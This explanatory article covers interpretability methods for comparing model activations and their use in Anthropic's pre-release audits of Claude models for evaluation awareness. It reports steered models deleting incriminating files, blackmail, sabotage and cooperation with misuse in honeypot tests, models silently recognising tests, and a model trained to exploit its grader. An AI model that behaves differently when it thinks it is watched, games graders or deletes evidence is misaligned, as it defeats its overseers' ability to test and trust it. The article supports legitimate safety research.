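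To check how much each step of the algorithm contributed, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of removing the heads responsible for that step by the effect of removing everything that could influence that point in the circuit. Across checkpoints and model sizes, this ratio stayed above 70% for name-mover and copy-suppression heads and was generally above 50% for the other steps. Some details varied, since Pythia-160M doesn't use one type of head that the larger models do.

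This supports comparing models by function instead of by individual heads. But the evidence comes from one algorithm in one model family, and Tigges and colleagues expect that results could differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

Larger models also had larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and the number of components ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. If more heads perform the same function, how strongly any single head activates is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on that function.

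### Self-repair

Ablation can underestimate a component's importance because other components make up for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training and so might be expected to teach redundancy.

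Rushing and Nanda measured this for single heads. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If nothing else reacted, removing the head would lower the score by exactly that amount. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For a head with a direct effect of 0.5, whose removal lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

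Compensation by later components can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a head in a small model has a direct effect of 0.5, and no other component compensates for its removal. Removing it then has a total effect of 0.5. The corresponding head in a larger model has a direct effect of 0.8, but later components replace 0.7 of it, so removing it has a total effect of 0.1. Ablation makes the head look one-fifth as important in the larger model, although its direct effect on the prediction is larger there.

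Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many late-layer heads in models from several families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. They argue that this is often acceptable in circuit analysis, which only needs to establish whether a component matters. Comparing activation strengths between models is more demanding because it depends on the size of the effect.

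#### Compensation through normalisation

Some of the repair doesn't involve any component taking over the job. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ is the normalisation factor before the removal and $S'$ the factor after it, the score changes by

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

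when no other component changes. With a score of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a direct effect of 0.5, this is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in the norm therefore hides more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they treat the figure as a rough guide. Replacing a head's output with zeros can change the norm most, and for one head in Pythia-160M it sometimes raised the score of the correct token.

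The rest comes from later components that respond to the change. Some MLP neurons partly cancel what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1 to a score and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Copy-suppression heads work in a similar way. In the task with John and Mary, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to two such heads when three name-mover heads are removed.

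Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair might also keep performance stable when heads change roles during training, but they didn't test this. Self-repair could also have helped preserve predictions in the gating study, since every layer after the altered block could respond to the change.

A researcher can reduce the problem by jointly removing all the heads that do the same job, or by holding the later components and the normalisation factor at their original values during the removal. Reporting the direct effect alongside the total effect also helps, because a large gap between them is a sign of compensation.

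### The same dispute in brain imaging

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare brain scans of children and adults, or of skilled and unskilled readers. A stronger response in one group could mean that its members do more of some kind of processing, do it less efficiently, use another strategy, or perform the task less well. In *Interpreting developmental changes in neuroimaging signals* (2010), Poldrack discussed the difficulties of interpreting such differences as signs of development. He later argued, in *Is “efficiency” a useful concept in cognitive neuroscience?* (2014), that calling a brain with weaker activation "more efficient" only redescribes the data, since it doesn't specify what the neurons do differently.

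Functional MRI can't distinguish neurons that fire more strongly from neurons that fire for longer, as Poldrack points out in the slides *Improving the validity of brain-behavior associations*. A feature's average activation over a text has the same weakness, but in a language model researchers can check the activation at every token.

Differences in how difficult a prompt is for each model are harder to remove. *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands* reports that more intelligent people showed lower brain activity than others when everyone worked on the same problems, but similar activity when the problems were equally hard for each person. The group differences were significant only under a lenient statistical threshold, but the design suits language models well. A prompt that is easy for a 12-billion-parameter model may be nearly impossible for one with 160 million, so a researcher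 could compare the models' activations on prompts that both predict equally well and see whether the difference in strength remains.

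## Activation changes in audits of frontier models

Developers of commercial models now compare activations between training snapshots as part of their safety checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, describes what the company believes was the first audit of a leading language model's internals before release.

The researchers worried that safety tests might make the model look safer than it would be in real use. As training went on, the model wrote more often during these tests that the situation looked like a test, and models that write this rarely go on to misbehave. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it, and then its activations might be the only sign.

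### How Anthropic compared the snapshots

The comparison covered post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant.

1. The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot.
2. It applied the same SAE to other snapshots and checked that the reconstruction error and the sparsity stayed stable.
3. It ran eight data sets through an early post-training snapshot and the final model, and averaged each feature's activation over the tokens.
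4. For each data set, it looked for the features whose average had changed most. A language model wrote most of the feature labels. The researchers wrote some themselves, after looking at the texts that activate a feature and the output tokens that it makes more likely.

Four of the data sets tempt the model to misbehave. One contains synthetic honeypots, invented scenarios in which the model works on its own and has a motive to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. The other three offer chances for blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime. Two more elicit the model's opinions and test whether it flatters users. The last two, random pretraining documents and ordinary chat questions, mostly serve as controls.

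The second step is needed because a dictionary may fit only the checkpoint it was trained on. This is probably less of a problem in post-training than in the early steps of Pythia, because most features have formed before post-training begins. But the total error could stay stable even if the direction of a weakly active feature has changed.

A feature's average activation over tokens can rise because the model applies the concept to more of the text or because it represents the concept more strongly where it already did. For example, a feature with a value of 10 on 2% of the tokens averages 0.2. The average triples if the feature fires on 6% of the tokens at the same strength, or on the same 2% at a strength of 30.

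On the honeypots, the team averaged feature activations over the prompts only, so both snapshots processed the same tokens. On the other three misbehaviour tests, it included the model's responses. If the final model writes "this looks like a test", a feature for fake content may be responding to that sentence. The honeypot results are therefore the least confounded.

### Features that rose and fell

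Four features stood out to the researchers. "Fake or suspicious content" activates on false statements and made-up terms, and makes tokens like "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. "Fictional content and entities" makes the token "fictional" more likely. "Machine-generated text" responds to boilerplate and nonsense. "Rationalism and AI safety" responds to websites like LessWrong, where people discuss AI risk. The table shows where these features, and a fifth that the researchers did not emphasise, rank among the ten features whose activation rose most on each misbehaviour test.

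| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The four features fill 10 of the 40 places. The feature numbers exceed one million, so several features about fakery and fiction are unlikely to have reached these lists by chance. Most of the other places went to features for things such as document formatting and code syntax.

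The team's description suggests that it ranked features by the raw change in their average activation. If so, the lists favour features with large activations. A feature that went from 10 to 12 would rank above one that went from 0.1 to 0.9, although the second grew ninefold. The lists could therefore omit a weakly active feature that became much more active.

On the honeypot tests, the features whose activation fell most include one for mystical and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Jailbreak attempts are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic interprets these drops as a sign of genuine improvement. On the opinion questions, a feature for AI self-reflection fell most.

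Activations changed very little on the pretraining documents. This is evidence against a general increase in the size of the residual stream, which should have raised activations there too. Activations changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but nine of the ten features that rose most concerned the layout of a chat, such as the colon after "Human". Post-training evidently changes activations on anything that looks like a conversation, whether or not it is a test.

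### Steering the model away from recognising tests

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the team steered the model against 14 vectors at every token. The vectors were the four features above, six more SAE features connected with fiction, dreams or tests, and four differences between activations on paired prompts. One pair contrasts "The following is a fictional scenario" with "The following is a real scenario".

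The team scaled all the SAE vectors to the same length, a fixed multiple of the average activation norm at that layer. It multiplied the paired-prompt vectors by a common factor, so their lengths still differed. One paired-prompt vector may have worked better than another only because it was longer.

Without steering, the model mentioned a test on over 80% of the 100 honeypot prompts and never misbehaved. All the vectors reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test. Some also led to misaligned actions, usually on 1–5% of the prompts and at most on 8–9%. Ten random SAE features of the same length had smaller effects on how often the model mentioned a test and produced no misaligned actions.

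The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of these honeypot prompts, and Anthropic stresses that the steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did worse. But the most affected version gave 8 misaligned responses out of 100, a rate with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%, so it could be as bad as its predecessor.

The random features show that not every change of this size causes misbehaviour. They are a fairly weak control, though, because a random feature is usually inactive on a given prompt, while the team chose several of the test-related features because they were highly active on the prompts in question. A feature for JSON formatting also became more active on the honeypots, so removing it would be a better control.

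The effect also varied between data sets. On 50 research sabotage prompts, steering produced one or a few misaligned actions, compared with a rate of over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the financial crimes prompts, it produced none. An earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and in some cases it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. The difference between snapshots suggests that later training also made the model safer in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

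In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and never mentioned a test. When the team subtracted a vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", the model deleted them. The unsteered model may have silently recognised the test, or steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, since the steered model didn't deliberate about the deletion.

#### Predicting individual responses

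Steering shows what happens when researchers change a feature, but not how much the feature matters in normal operation. The team therefore collected 10 responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts and tested whether the four features predicted the outcome. It used the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned a test in too many of its responses to allow a reliable analysis.

The features were moderately good at separating responses that mentioned a test from those that didn't. Among the responses that didn't, they separated aligned from misaligned behaviour only weakly, though better than chance. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the variation.

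When the team used only the activations on the prompt, the predictions became even weaker. This is partly unavoidable because the activations on a prompt are identical for all ten responses to it. If a model misbehaved in exactly three of ten responses to every prompt, the prompt's activations couldn't predict anything, even if the feature strongly affected the overall rate. The weak predictions therefore limit how much the features can explain differences between responses, but they are weaker evidence about how much the features contribute to the average rate of misbehavior.

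### Explanations for the rise

Anthropic found that activation of the "fake or suspicious content" feature rose during training, and that inhibiting the feature increased misbehaviour. It infers that the rise is probably partly responsible for the fall in misbehaviour on these tests. The team doesn't think the model was trying to deceive anyone. Recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, and the steered model mostly followed harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own goals. The team found no deception or secrecy features among those that changed, though it calls these experiments "far from airtight".

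The steering results don't establish that the rise in this feature caused the fall in misbehaviour. The team chose the steering strength to get the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent, which may be much larger than the change training made. A more direct test would set the feature in the final model back to its values in the early snapshot, token by token, and count the misaligned actions. If the count stayed at zero, the rise in this feature alone wouldn't explain the improvement.

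The rise might also come from the model getting better at detecting wrongdoing, rather than at recognising tests. The honeypots contain a lot of suspicious material, such as payments that someone wants to hide, so the model would represent fraud more strongly in these prompts, as it would in a real company's emails. Inhibiting the feature would then make the model less careful everywhere, which would produce the same steering result.

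Anthropic considers a related possibility, that its vectors mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, but thinks this less likely because the paired prompts never mention good or bad conduct. This is a good argument for vectors made from those prompts, and subtracting the "fictional" direction increased several kinds of concerning behaviour in longer simulated conversations. The argument is weaker for a feature that promotes the word "fraud". It would help to run the same comparison on realistic agent tasks with the same emails and tools but no temptation. If the feature rose just as much on those tasks, the change would reflect general training for this kind of work.

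Feature labels can also be inaccurate, as Ma and colleagues found for "reasoning" features. The feature that rose most on the financial crimes test is labeled "sexual roleplay". Presumably it responds to something broader, such as role-playing in general, and the labels that seem to fit the explanation better could also be too narrow.

A more mundane explanation is that the model may have become familiar with one style of scenario without getting better at recognising tests in general. Anthropic notes that the synthetic honeypots closely resemble scenarios it used in training. Consistent with this, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't especially good at recognising tests when asked directly. Anthropic similarly thinks that the ability was probably there near the start of post-training, and that the model came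 to use it more readily.

### The same analysis in later Claude models

Two months later, the developers could test the training explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the company had removed the training material it suspected of encouraging the model to think about tests, and the new model never trained on anything like the honeypots.

At first this seemed to work. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early snapshot mentioned a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, at 12.7% versus 26.5% without extended reasoning and 17.1% versus 36.3% with it. When asked directly to tell tests from real use, the snapshot was 2 to 3% more accurate, so a model can mention tests less often while recognising them slightly better. By the end of training, mentions had risen again to about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suspects that training the model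 to think about the motives behind a user's request had encouraged it to consider testing as one of them.

The internal features didn't follow the same pattern. The team tracked selected features on transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful responses, and saw no substantial rise in those for recognising tests. But on the misbehaviour tests, a feature for "narrative storytelling prose" was among the ten that rose most, and it ranked second on two of the tests. The team calls the significance of this unclear and suggests that the model may increasingly treat the scenarios as stories. In the earlier audit, researchers had counted a rise in a feature for fictional content as evidence that the model recognised tests. Whether two audits agree can therefore depend on how researchers interpret similar feature labels.

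In the same card, Anthropic describes a feature that it interprets as fraud or deception, which promotes the tokens "fake", "false" and "disguise". The feature also activated when a user asked the model to play a harmless human character, for instance in customer service training, so a feature whose top tokens suggest deceit can evidently respond to pretence more generally.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 repeats both parts of the analysis. On the blackmail, sabotage and crime scenarios, features for AIs in science fiction and for AIs explaining their own nature became less active during post-training. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests. Features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active on tests of flattery, where users often make such claims. The team saw nothing comparable to the "dramatic increase"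 in evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The steering experiments in these three audits differ in ways that make them hard to compare:

| Model | Steering strength | Control | Largest effects on misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tuned for each experiment | Ten random SAE features | From 0% to 8–9% on honeypots |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.25 of the average norm, at the middle layer | Random SAE features | Modest rise in simulated conversations |
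| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.1, applied at all layers | Paired prompts on neutral subjects | Moderate rise in simulated conversations, for one vector |

A strength of 0.1 at all layers can add up to a larger change than 0.25 at one layer, because each layer adds to the same residual stream. If ten successive layers each added 0.1 of the stream's norm in the same direction, and nothing removed it, the total would reach 1.0. The team scaled the vectors for Claude Opus 4.6 by one common factor, set so that a strength of 1.0 matched the average activation norm at the middle layer. This keeps the vectors' relative sizes across layers, but the same strength can be a different fraction of the norm at each layer.

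In Claude Opus 4.5, steering random features also raised misaligned behaviour, but less than steering the test-related ones, so Anthropic attributes part of the effect to steering itself. For Claude Opus 4.6, it built the control vectors from pairs of sentences like "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Because these come from the same procedure as the real vectors, they are a fairer comparison than random features would be.

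In Claude Opus 4.6, only inhibiting the vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation" clearly increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggests that the model may cooperate with misuse more in real conditions than the tests indicate. It also suggests that representing a situation as a possible test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, which would protect it in real use as well. Steering can't separate these explanations, because both predict that inhibiting the vector would make the model less cautious.

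### From average changes to monitoring

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes using SAE features to monitor transcripts sampled periodically from post-training. The team trained the SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network. It flagged a transcript if the highest activation of any feature related to a concern, such as deception or unsafe behaviour, was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. It then grouped the flagged transcripts with the help of another Claude model and reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

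Percentiles put each feature on its own scale, so features with large values don't crowd out those with small ones. But long transcripts may trigger more flags, just as longer problems got higher raw scores in *CircuitLens*. Percentiles also depend on the reference set, so if activations generally grow during training and the reference set stays the same, the number of flags could rise without any change in behaviour.

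Features for transgressive actions activated while the model broke rules or took unsafe steps. In steering experiments, the same features could make such actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, where they seemed to make the transgression more salient and lead the model to hold back. Researchers therefore couldn't tell from an increase in one of these features' activation between two snapshots whether the model had become more dangerous or more careful.

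Anthropic also found that some overly aggressive actions became more common during post-training, though many were already present beforehand. It traced some of them to training examples that had rewarded them, but had difficulty explaining the changes by more general internal mechanisms.

### Describing activations in words

The SAE comparisons depend on a fixed list of features and on short labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced both with free text. Their method uses two copies of the model under study:

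1. The verbaliser receives one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it, less than 500 tokens long.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction, and trains the reconstructor to reduce the error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

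where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. Nothing in this error requires the text to be readable. The group therefore first trained the verbaliser to write summaries of the text that produced the activation, which already explained 30–40% of the variance. Training for reconstruction raised this to 60–80%.

Karvonen and colleagues trained "activation oracles" to answer questions about activations. Training an oracle requires examples with known answers, while a natural language autoencoder needs only activations. Chalnev independently developed a verbaliser and reconstructor similar to the autoencoder's.

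Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length one, so the method's descriptions can't show whether activations were larger in one snapshot than in another. A description also includes a concept or leaves it out, without a number for its strength. Researchers can count how often a concept appears in the descriptions, but that count doesn't measure how strongly the model represents it.

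The descriptions also often invented details, such as a quotation that the text didn't contain, though they usually got the theme right. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Descriptions helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. They referred to the language well before the model replied in it. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

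#### Measuring recognition of tests that the model never mentions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the descriptions referred to a test. In a control of 50 real coding sessions, they counted two, both about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 tests, they counted more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output.

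The any-of-50 rule magnifies small error rates. If 0.1% of descriptions wrongly referred to a test, and errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. At an error rate of 1%, 39% would. A modest change in how the verbaliser writes could therefore look like a large change in the model. The measure can also miss cases where the model recognises a test. On the blackmail test, it identified fewer aware transcripts than could be found from the model's own written remarks, apparently because the 50 tokens often fell outside the passage where the model mentioned being tested.

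To support the measure, the group made changes that should affect the rate. Steering the model towards recognising tests raised the rate and steering it away lowered it. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is suitable for comparing conditions, but that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

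Comparisons across models are harder still. The group used different budgets to train verbalisers for three Claude models. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 explained the least variance but did best on four of five tests of how informative its descriptions were, so reconstruction quality is a poor way to judge which model's descriptions carry more information.

The verbaliser also changes as it trains. In another experiment, the group studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. References to this hidden aim became more common in the descriptions as the verbaliser trained, with an unexplained spike halfway through training, even though the model under study did not change. If a developer trained a new verbaliser for each snapshot, differences between verbalisers could look like changes in the model.

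The choice of layer also mattered. A verbaliser just before the middle of the network mentioned the hidden aim, but one placed two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits that came from that aim. Measuring at a later layer can therefore make a concept seem to disappear.

In an audit of the same model, automated investigators using a natural language autoencoder identified the hidden aim without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any of the set-ups. An SAE could reveal a feature for one odd habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the concept linking the habits. This suggests that a list of the most-changed SAE features could miss an important change between snapshots if no single feature in the dictionary represents it.

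Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model from June 2026, extends the analysis from tests to grading. The model's awareness that its work would be graded increased during training, was lower in deployment settings, and wasn't always visible in its output. When Anthropic steered against this awareness, the model communicated differently in coding tasks. Many training tasks do have a grader, so part of the increase may just be the model learning that fact.
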